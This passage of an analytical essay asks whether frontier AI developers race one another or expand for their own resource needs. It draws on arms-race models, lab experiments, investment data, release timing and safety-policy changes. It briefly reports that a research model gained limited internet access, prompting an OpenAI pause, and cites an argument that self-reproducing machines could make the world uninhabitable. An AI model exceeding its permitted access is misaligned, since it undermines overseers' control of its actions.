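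The theory is also hard to disprove, because buying from more suppliers, building one's own data centres and forming closer ties with a single supplier would all confirm it. Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct to bring economic advantages, which might be enough to explain it. Its deals with SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, look more like a search for capacity than an escape from competitors, since SpaceX also develops AI. The three cloud companies are dangerous suppliers partly because they are rivals. If they had no AI products to reserve chips for, Anthropic would have less reason to fear that they would supply it last.

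### Energy and growing systems

Some writers use physics to explain the pressure to acquire resources. Alfred Lotka argued in 1922 that natural selection favours organisms that capture more energy, as long as unused energy is available. The ecologist Howard Odum developed this into the maximum power principle, which holds that the systems that put energy to use fastest prevail, even if they waste much of it.

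A simple machine illustrates the trade-off. A force F drives it against a load L, and it moves at a speed proportional to F − L. Its useful power is then proportional to

L(F − L)

With no load, the machine runs fast but does no useful work. If the load L equals the force F, it wastes no energy but doesn't move. Its power is greatest when L is half of F, where it wastes half the energy.

For an AI developer, this might mean running chips at full speed even when running them slower would use less electricity per answer. That is at least a prediction about a particular company, but comparing financial costs leads to the same prediction without Odum's theory. In an earlier example, a $40,000 chip cost its owner $16,000 a year before electricity. If it draws one kilowatt all year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity adds about $700. Running the chip 10% slower would waste $1,600 of its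 yearly cost to save part of that $700, so an owner considering only money would keep it at full speed.

Nate Hagens, who writes about energy and economics, has described the world economy as a "superorganism" that nobody steers. People and companies seek financial gain, which usually requires energy, and the economy as a whole keeps using more of it. On this view, if one developer gave up its electricity, somebody else would probably use it. Because this is a claim about total energy use, it could be true whether or not developers were racing each other, and it can't be used to predict which of them would build the next data centre.

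Forrest Landry's argument about substrate needs concerns a more distant future. Machines need certain materials, temperatures and supplies of energy to keep working. Landry argues that if machines could maintain and reproduce themselves without people, the variants that got more of what they needed would spread, until the machines had changed the world to suit their needs and made it uninhabitable for us. That may be a reason for a developer not to build such machines, but it can't explain why a company with human staff, customers and lenders is ordering chips now.

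Thermodynamics can also be used to argue against slowing AI development. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, hold that open systems naturally evolve to increase the flow of energy through them, and that halting the growth of intelligence would go against the nature of life. They accept that computing heats the planet, but hope AI will cut enough waste elsewhere to compensate, for example by planning better shipping routes.

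But a company can't infer what it ought to do from a tendency in nature, and the paper leaves the choice open. It describes four possible paths. In one, society uses all the energy that AI saves for more computing. In another, regulation preserves much of the saving, and total energy use settles below its old level. Both paths are consistent with the laws of physics, and so is a developer's decision to pause or to continue, so those laws can't determine which it chooses.

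### Whether inventions have a fixed order

The startup Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, applies a similar idea to technology. In a 2025 blog post, *The future of AI is already written*, it argued that physical constraints and economic incentives have fixed the rough course of civilisation's future. It said people will develop about the same technologies in about the same order whatever they choose now, including AI that can replace human workers.

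Mechanize's best evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the patent office on the same day. Mechanize adds that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, monumental buildings and standing armies after thousands of years apart. It also infers from sales by the chip designer Nvidia that enough compute to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained the model about two years later, in 2022.

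Drago's *Technocalvinism*, written for the Cosmos Institute, answers the post claim by claim. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Romans made a concrete that nobody could reproduce for nearly two thousand years. People can also make a technology arrive sooner. Governments subsidised renewable energy long before it could compete with coal, and the United States reached the Moon by spending money that no market would have provided. Drago counts AI as an example, because Google gave away the design behind modern language models and OpenAI began as a charity whose donors expected no return.

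Drago co-founded a company that builds AI meant to keep people useful in the economy, so he is not a neutral critic. He points out that Mechanize has a business interest in the opposite view, because it needs to recruit people to build the future it calls inevitable. He also objects that Mechanize's claim is impossible to refute, because any technology that people failed to develop can be dismissed afterward as not important enough.

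Simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because a list of inventions leaves out everything that people could have invented and never did. The famous pairs of inventors also read much of the same science and often hoped for the same reward. The pairs do show that one inventor hardly mattered. Without Bell, the world would still have had Gray's telephone, but that depended on Gray working on the same problem. If one frontier developer closed, the others would probably build similar models before long, but we can infer very little from that about what a developer would do if all the others closed.

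Even a fixed order of development would leave the timing open. GPT-4 was trained two years after enough compute became available to train it. That is a short time in the history of technology, but long enough for training compute to grow 25-fold at the recent rate. Mechanize accepts that people may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology, and denies only that they can forgo it permanently, so developers could pace themselves for years without contradicting that view.

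Its case for inevitability also relies on the need to keep up with competitors. It says that a nation that refuses AI will "quickly fall far behind the rest of the world", and that companies failing to recognise where the technology is going will struggle or have to adapt.

### Selection among competing firms

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian pointed out that an industry can look as if its companies are trying to maximise profit even when they aren't. Some companies happen to do profitable things, and those survive. Similarly, the AI developers that survive could be the ones that happen to gather a lot of compute, even if they never set out to maximise it.

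Suppose ten developers start at equal size. One spends everything it earns on compute and doubles its computing capacity each year, while the other nine each increase theirs by 50%. Each developer ignores the others.

| | Eager developer's share of compute | Growth of the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 10% | 55% a year |
| **After 5 years** | 32% | 66% a year |
| **After 10 years** | 66% | 83% a year |

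The industry speeds up even though no company has changed its behaviour. Someone who saw only the industry totals might conclude that developers had started racing or that some inner drive was getting stronger.

If chips and customers are plentiful, the nine slower companies in this example only end up with a smaller share of the total. But if supply is limited, the eager company takes some chips and customers that the others would have had, and a few of the nine may not survive. Seeking resources then helps a company because others are competing for the same supply. This is true even if no company reacts to its rivals, which would make each developer's k zero in Richardson's equation. Competition would still determine which developers survived, and Lotka's principle and Landry's argument both depend on this kind of selection.

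It is hard to say how much selection has shaped today's developers, because they are few and young, and bankruptcy has had little time to remove the weaker ones. Investors can act faster by refusing to fund a company that falls behind. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic plans to use AI to improve its own AI, expects to lose to its rivals if it fails, and will not slow its development unless the industry does too. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* instead attributes the company's rush for compute to customer demand it hadn't expected. Both explanations may be right, since a customer Anthropic couldn't serve might have gone to OpenAI.

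The test of removing a developer's rivals could therefore have different results after one month and after several years. At first the developer would have the same contracts, staff and plans, and would carry on building much as before. Later, with no rivals to take its customers or investors, it could let some of the contracts run out and grow more slowly. Its creditors would partly determine how much it slowed, because Broadcom would still expect repayment with interest.

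## Whether developers respond to one another

Researchers can test whether frontier developers respond to one another by finding a case where one changed course for reasons of its own and checking whether the others then changed theirs. They cannot remove a developer's rivals to see what it would do without them. A clear response would support an incentive-game explanation more than the lack of one would weaken it, because racing may be a developer's best choice whatever its rivals do.

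### Spending that rises together

The hyperscalers have all raised their spending for several years running, which looks like a race. Richardson's equation shows why it might not be one. If the drag a is 1, a developer's yearly spending settles at

x = g + ky

where g is what it would spend for its own reasons, y is its rival's spending and k is the reaction coefficient. The table follows two identical developers in each of two imaginary industries.

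| | Industry without a reaction (k = 0) | Industry with a reaction (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Year 1: g for each developer** | 100 | 50 |
| **Year 1: spending of each** | 100 | 100 |
| **Year 2: g for each developer** | 150 | 75 |
| **Year 2: spending of each** | 150 | 150 |
| **Year 3: g rises by 10 for the first developer only** | 160 and 150 | 163 and 157 |

The two industries look identical for two years, because something like a better chip raises g for both developers at once. They differ only in the third year, when the first developer alone has a new reason to spend. Its rival then raises its spending by 7 in one industry and not at all in the other.

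Economists call this the reflection problem, after a 1993 paper by Charles Manski, who compared it to working out whether a person moves a mirror image or the image moves the person. The usual remedy is to find a change that affects one firm but not its rivals. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013), used tax credits from American states, which made research cheaper for some firms than for their competitors. Such changes are rare in frontier AI because there are few developers, and they buy many of their chips from the same designer and sell to many of the same customers.

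### What research on weapons found

Scholars of arms races faced the same difficulty decades ago. In *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics*, Barry Buzan and Eric Herring (1998) gave three explanations for why states arm. In the action–reaction model, a state arms because of what a possible enemy does. In the domestic structure model, it arms under pressure from its own armed services, weapons makers and politicians with jobs to protect. In the technological imperative model, it arms because technology keeps improving and its forces have to keep modernising, whoever the enemy is. The first model corresponds to an incentive-game explanation of AI development. The other two are closer to a resource explanation, in which the pressure comes from lenders and cloud contracts instead of weapons makers.

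States have sometimes announced in advance how they would respond to a rival. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told Parliament that Britain would lay down two battleships for every one that Germany added to its existing programme, which amounts to a reaction coefficient of 2.

Other official claims to be reacting to a rival are less convincing. In the 1960s the United States developed missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads, and officials justified them as a response to Soviet missile defences. A treaty strictly limited those defences in 1972, but the United States kept deploying the missiles. Either the Soviet defences had never been the main reason for the programme, or it had gained supporters who wanted it regardless of those defences.

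Attempts to fit Richardson's equation to later arms races have given mixed results. Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith found signs of a stable reaction between India and Pakistan but little sign of one between Greece and Turkey, although the two openly treated each other as a threat. Part of the problem is too little data, since a country sets its defence budget once a year and a rivalry may change character within a few decades. A similar study of AI would have even less data, because each hyperscaler has reported about sixteen quarters of spending since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

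Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that the Soviet Union built weapons both when the United States built them and when it cut back. He meant that American restraint had achieved nothing. The Soviet government would have behaved this way if it ignored the Americans and served its own arms industry, but also if it feared them so much that building was its best choice whatever the United States did.

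### People racing in a laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers set the payoffs and record every move. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them to run companies racing against each other. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

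Each unsafe choice a player made also raised the risk that they would lose all their earnings if they won. For a winner who had been unsafe in every round, this risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. It was half that for a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds, and losers did not face it.

The researchers preregistered a comparison between the 60% and 90% groups, expecting people to play more safely when the risk was higher, but found no difference. They also expected a person's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, and it didn't. They added the 10% group later.

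A further search for patterns found that the strongest was a response to the rival. The analysis covered 2,888 choices that 338 people made after the first round. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate is barely significant by the usual statistical standard, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move. For a player who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the combined estimates point slightly the other way, towards more unsafe play when ahead.

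The payoffs explain much of this behaviour. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival is always unsafe. A player who is also always unsafe can expect 27 points in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group, while one who is always safe can expect 5. Matching the rival therefore gives a higher expected score even at the highest risk.

If the rival is always safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize instead of half of it. The risk of losing everything is then about 7% in one group and 10% in the other, and the expected payoff is 103 and 99 points respectively, compared with 59 for a player who never takes the risk. One unsafe choice therefore raised the expected payoff substantially in both groups, which may be why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made so little difference.

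So people respond to a rival when the rules reward them for it. The experiment can't show that AI companies play under such rules. It also can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to having a rival, because every participant had one. A lone player sure of the prize would have had much less to gain from being unsafe, but the experiment didn't include that case. The danger also fell only on the player who created it, whereas the disasters in most AI race models strike everyone. Finally, each choice came after a history that both players shared, so Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the link between one player's move and the other's next move as cause and effect.

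### Language models in the same race

A group including both researchers had language models play the same game for *Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026. The group compared how often each model chose unsafe development in the first five rounds and which facts about the race best predicted its choices.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 56% | Rival's last move |
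| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% | Nothing stood out |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% | Rival's last move |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% | Gap in progress |

Three Gemini models chose unsafe development between 73% and 83% of the time, and the level of risk best predicted the choices of two of them. GPT-5.4-nano's average was within two percentage points of the human average, but it did not share the human pattern of response. An average therefore may not show whether a player is reacting to anyone, which is also a reason not to infer much from industry totals.

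In races with three to five players, a short description of the company's executive could reverse the effect of a model's position on its choices. With no description, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described an executive who liked risk, the figures were 63% and 50%. Adding players had no consistent effect.

The researchers also checked whether a model could follow the game, but they audited only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was already old. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. More capable models may do far better, but the researchers didn't audit them. The study's results can't be used to predict a company's behaviour, because one line in a prompt could make a model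 that took more risks when behind take more when ahead instead.

### Investment by competing companies

No published study isolates how much one frontier developer changes its spending or speed because another has changed its own. The closest studies either assume that developers react to one another or measure something related.

Two economic models explain the investment boom using different assumptions. In *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, companies compete for a few dominant positions and invest about 50% more than would be efficient. Where customers respond less to price, they invest about three times the efficient amount. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) instead treats the boom as a bet on a sharp rise in productivity. Its scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to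 economic growth by 2030. The spending figures alone don't rule out either explanation.

Rising prices can also make companies appear to be responding to one another. According to TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026), shortages, especially of memory chips, forced hyperscalers to raise their spending plans in the first quarter of 2026. When memory becomes more expensive, every company's budget can rise in the same quarter even if none of them orders more servers.

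Comparing companies with different exposure to AI provides a little evidence about whether they respond to one another. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that firms with greater exposure increased their capital expenditure faster in the three quarters that ended between October 2025 and June 2026, even compared with others in the same industry. We would expect this if each firm were responding to its own opportunities. But a firm can also be exposed to AI because a competitor might use it to take the firm's customers, so the result doesn't rule out rivalry.

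*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that Apple, unlike the other big technology companies, did not sharply raise its investment relative to revenue, while Amazon planned to spend around $200 billion in 2026. Apple had the money and the same rivals, so a rival's spending evidently doesn't force a rich company to follow. The resource-based explanation is that Apple held back because it has no large cloud business in which to sell the extra compute. A defender of the incentive-game explanation can answer that Apple was never competing with these companies in AI development, since it mainly sells devices and can buy or rent AI from others.

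### What a developer loses when a rival releases a model

Sales of models provide better evidence of how much a developer loses when rivals release newer ones. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between companies' models by changing one line of code. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The original company's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how interchangeable customers consider one company's models.

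A developer that stopped improving its models would soon lose nearly all of its share of this market, which is a strong reason to keep up. But these customers have chosen to be able to switch easily, and large companies with negotiated contracts probably move more slowly. A frontier model's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks and its share of role-play in about seven months, while its share of translation doesn't decline. Because the market was growing so fast, the typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less on the platform than it had at the start.

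Zhang and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of rivals by comparing periods with and without a release, because very few periods had none. An older model's share typically fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, and by 21% in the few four-week periods with no such release nearby. They instead worked out which models gained the share that others lost. This shows how rivals affect a developer's sales, but not how the developer responds.

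Their estimates even suggest that a rival's progress could discourage a developer from improving its own model, because a stronger rival reduces the extra profit from a further improvement if prices stay the same. The developer may therefore stand to lose more by not improving its model, even though each improvement would add less profit. Which effect matters more depends on whether the developer is deciding to stay in the market or deciding how much to invest once it is there.

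### Releases that come close together

Developers can change a release date more easily than a data centre, so their reactions to one another should appear first in release dates. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two developers whose products improve the longer they delay release. In the main example, the first to release gets 70% of the market. A developer with no rival waits 2.4 units of time and releases at 91% of maximum quality. Two rivals both release at 0.38 units, at only 32% of maximum quality, because neither wants the other to release first.

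The model predicts that releases will cluster, and Qi cites November 2025 as confirmation. That month, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, xAI released Grok 4.1, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Qi says these releases came within six days, but the dates in the paper run from 12 to 24 November. The paper includes no statistical test of whether such a cluster is unusual.

If four developers each released seven models a year, independently and at random, about one release in 115 would be followed within twelve days by releases from all three of the others. That would happen about once in four years. If each released twelve models a year, the figure would be about one in 29, or more than one such release every year. The November 2025 releases would therefore be a striking coincidence if we count only major models, but an ordinary one if we count every model.

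Developers could also release at about the same time for shared reasons, such as the arrival of new chips or the wish to sell before the end of the year. Zhang and colleagues show that a developer has reason to release at intervals even if its rivals release nothing. Each release has a fixed cost, for testing and for preparing to serve the model, so the developer saves up improvements until they justify that cost. As more developers do this, the gaps between releases across the industry shrink even if no developer releases more often.

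Qi's assumption that the first developer to release keeps 70% of the market also fits badly with the OpenRouter data, where an advantage fades within weeks. Such a brief advantage gives a developer less reason to rush out an unfinished model, but perhaps more reason to respond quickly when a rival takes its customers.

OpenAI seems to have responded to Google in December 2025. Qi reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" and moved resources away from planned products after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests. This is among the clearest cases of one frontier developer responding to another, since the company changed what its staff were working on. OpenAI changed how it divided its resources, but this doesn't show that it bought more compute than it would have otherwise.

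### Safety testing and promises that depend on rivals

Competition may also shorten the time between finishing a model and selling it. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine its new models, when testers of GPT-4 had had months. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Faster testing methods would shorten the schedule even without rivals, and an outsider can't easily tell how much of the change was due to them and how much to competition.

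Some developers have policies that depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI promised in its founding charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). In April 2025, however, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its handling of dangerous capabilities, to allow it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment.

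In February 2026, Anthropic went further and removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause training or delay releases when its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop if competitors carried on.

These clauses are the closest equivalent in AI to Churchill's policy of building two battleships for each extra one Germany built. If the incentive-game explanation is right, the clauses exist because each company would accept stricter safety rules if the others did, but won't risk being the only one to follow them. But a company that wanted to keep growing for its own income would also find a promise to pause expensive, and "our rivals won't stop" is a more attractive reason to give for dropping it than "our customers are paying". A clause that permits a company to respond to a rival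 also doesn't show that the company has done so.

Executives' statements are weak evidence for the same reason. Executives tend to cite demand when talking to investors and competitors when talking to critics, and they may believe both explanations. The American officials who cited Soviet missile defences to justify multiple warheads may also have been sincere. A company's behaviour after its stated reason goes away is better evidence.

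### The proposal to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. As Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools pacing would require.

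The heads of competing companies said they would like to go more slowly, but none of them offered to do it alone. The incentive-game explanation is that players in a coordination game would behave this way if they could not yet verify what the others were doing. If that is right, better verification tools should slow development.

On a resource explanation, the support required little sacrifice, because nobody had to cancel a training run or a data centre until an agreement existed, and nobody yet had the tools to enforce one. Anthropic's huge commitments to buy compute don't contradict its chief executive's proposal, since a company that paces its research can still use compute to serve customers or study safety. But they show that the company expected to keep growing.

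Critics offered a third interpretation, that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. In that case, the leaders would be responding to their smaller rivals.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

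Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model, because each company would gain as much as before from speeding up. Audits that made safety research more productive would still reduce the danger, but companies would race faster, which would cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit.

He also calculates what would happen if one of the three developers in his model slowed down alone. Each developer starts by using 50% of its compute for research, and the chance of disaster starts at 75%.

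| One developer cuts its research share to | Each rival cuts its share to | Rivals' cut for each point the first gives up | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if all three make the first developer's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 46% | 0.10 | 68% | 52% |
| **5%** | 44% | 0.13 | 65% | 40% |
| **0.06%** | 35% | 0.30 | 57% | 6% |

The third column is a reaction coefficient for research speed. It is zero for a very small cut and reaches 0.3 only when the first developer almost stops. In this model, rivals respond to restraint, but too weakly for a company to achieve much by setting an example. These figures follow from Gan's assumptions about the prize and the danger, and nobody has estimated the real coefficient.

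The accord is poor evidence for either explanation because it had no requirements about speed, so it can't show which companies would have slowed down. The incentive-game explanation is that the companies accepted rules that would burden all of them equally and avoided the question of speed because each feared the others would cheat. The resource explanation is that they left out speed because each wanted it for its own sake.

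Antitrust law may also have had some influence. An agreement between competitors to limit what they produce can violate it, and Felstead argues that even the possibility of an investigation may deter developers from working together on safety. In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on what was allowed. If fear of prosecution keeps companies from agreeing to slow down, the absence of an agreement doesn't prove that none of them wanted one.

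### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI twice paused some of its work without waiting for other developers to do the same. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the second pause and the stricter containment under which work resumed.

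These pauses come closest to the test at the start of this section, because one developer changed its pace for an internal reason. The other developers' behaviour is harder to see. Meta introduced its most capable models on 12 October, and by 18 November Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But those models must have been in development well before OpenAI stopped, so we can learn almost nothing from their release dates about whether a rival sped up or slowed down in late September. We would need to know how much compute each company used for training each week, which they don't publish.

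Someone who favours an incentive-game explanation would point out that the pauses were short. At its recent growth rate, frontier training compute increases by about 5% in eleven days, so OpenAI lost little ground. It would have lost much more in a year. On the resource-based explanation, OpenAI stopped because of a fault in its own systems and resumed once it had dealt with the fault, and its rivals played little part in either decision. OpenAI also kept serving customers, so the pause did not cut off its income.

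The episode counts against the most pessimistic view of the race, that no developer can ever risk stopping first, because OpenAI did so twice in two months. But stopping for eleven days doesn't show that a company could stop for long.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026), the limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as a yardstick, which is calculated from a model's pretraining loss and measures how well the model predicts text.

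Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected its use to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, whose effects perplexity doesn't measure. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated OpenAI's o3 and the much weaker GPT-4o as nearly equal.

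In this exchange, one developer responded quickly to another. If the incentive-game explanation is right, both companies were looking for a way out of a race that neither would leave on its own, and publishing comparable figures is a sensible first step towards the openness that pacing needs. The dispute over the measure would also matter a great deal, because a developer that could pass the test while secretly getting ahead would restart the race.

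A resource explanation focuses on the revenue a company would lose under the limits. Customers pay for capable models, so a company would rather accept a limit it won't reach soon, or one that doesn't restrict its most profitable methods. Talking about limits costs it almost nothing. The proposal will properly test the two explanations only when a limit prevents a developer from training a model that its customers would pay for, and the developer can see that its rivals have stopped at the same point.

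## Whether money or physical supply sets the pace

A developer that wants to match a rival still has to get chips, memory, electricity and money. If a shortage of one of these limits how much it can build, reacting more strongly to rivals may not lead it to build more. Microsoft, for example, reduced its spending plan for 2026 even though its customers wanted more computing capacity than it had.

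### Spending through the third quarter of 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. His figures, in billions of dollars, also show how much they raised their spending plans for the year.

| | Spent in third quarter | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
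| **Google** | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| **Meta** | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| **Microsoft** | 45.2 | Over 140 (his estimate) | 170 |
| **Total** | 210 | Over 640 | 720–740 |

Spending guidance for 2027 is still mostly qualitative. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars unless developers start pacing.

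Such figures are easy to misread. In April, Microsoft told investors it expected to invest about $190 billion in 2026. In July, it lowered this to about $175 billion, though its plans had hardly changed. It had raised its estimate of how long its data centres would last from 15 years to 25, which under accounting rules moved many future leases into a category that doesn't count as capital expenditure.

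In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that capacity Microsoft expected from other companies had arrived late. Microsoft had forecast spending of over $50 billion for the quarter and spent $45.2 billion, a shortfall about as large as the cut for the year. Some contracts for capacity on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Microsoft therefore postponed the spending, which it expects to speed up then.

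The opposite had happened a few months earlier, in the quarter to June, when Microsoft got some capacity into use ahead of plan and ran its existing chips more efficiently. It sold the extra capacity quickly, and its cloud business Azure grew by 43% instead of the 39% to 40% it had forecast. If supply was the binding constraint, we would expect sales to rise when supply came early and spending to fall when it came late, as they did. Money wasn't the constraint, since Microsoft returned more than $43 billion to its shareholders in the year to June.

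### How much of the increase is price

A company can spend more without getting more compute. In May, TrendForce (2026) forecast that capital expenditure by nine large cloud companies would total about $830 billion in 2026. By October, it had raised that forecast to $957 billion and its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes the growing budgets to both larger shipments and costlier components.

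Prices have risen most for memory. TrendForce found that contract prices for server DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, rose by 64% in the second half of 2025, and it expected a further rise of about 270% in 2026. Together, these increases would make server DRAM about six times as expensive as in mid-2025.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated in August that memory would take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also forecast that their total capital expenditure would grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. If 2025 spending is set at 100, these forecasts give the following amounts.

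| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory** | 93 | 202 |
| **Everything else** | 105 | 95 |
| **Total** | 198 | 297 |

Spending on memory rises by more than total spending in 2027, because spending on processors, buildings and power equipment falls by about 9%. The figures for 2026 also overstate how much more the companies are getting. If memory cost two and a half times as much on average as in 2025, total spending at 2025 prices would have risen by 42% instead of 98%. That memory price is an assumption, but 42% is not far from the growth of nearly 31% in server shipments forecast in TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). Server counts also understate growth in computing capacity, since a new server does more work than the one it replaces.

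The 68% figure looks high. It implies that these companies will spend about $940 billion on memory in 2027. In May, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) forecast a world market of about $1.28 trillion for that year, including the memory in every phone and laptop. Microsoft's own estimate of the price effect is also much lower. In April it attributed $25 billion, or 13%, of its planned 2026 spending to higher component prices. Higher prices have clearly contributed a good deal to the boom, but the sources disagree about how much. Part of the rise in capital expenditure may therefore reflect higher prices caused by shortages rather than faster building by developers.

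### The chain from packaging to minerals

An AI chip has three components that few companies can make. The logic die does the calculations. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast kind of DRAM, sit beside it and supply it with data. Advanced packaging joins the two with connections much denser than in ordinary electronics. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the logic dies and does most of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. A finished chip needs a data centre with electricity, and all this equipment needs minerals.

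| | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced packaging** | Binding early in the year, then easing | Still short, but by less |
| **High-bandwidth memory** | Binding for most of the year | Binding, probably through 2027 |
| **Logic dies** | Tight, but AI firms could outbid others | Tighter, with less left to outbid |
| **Electricity** | Binding in some places | Binding in some places |
| **Minerals** | Not binding | Not binding |

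Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The four biggest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) were using nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC then quickly expanded its capacity, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, according to estimates Epoch AI uses. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, citing TrendForce, projects 120,000–140,000 by the end of 2026, with the gap between supply and demand narrowing over the year from about 20% to 10%.

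HBM ran short as the packaging shortage eased. The same four designers took almost all of the HBM supply in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Newer chips also need more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as its H200. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The Decoder reports that making HBM takes about three times as much factory capacity as making ordinary DRAM, which helps explain why memory for other servers and phones has also become so expensive.

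Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the machines to equip them. These offers suggest that a lack of money is not the main thing holding those customers back.

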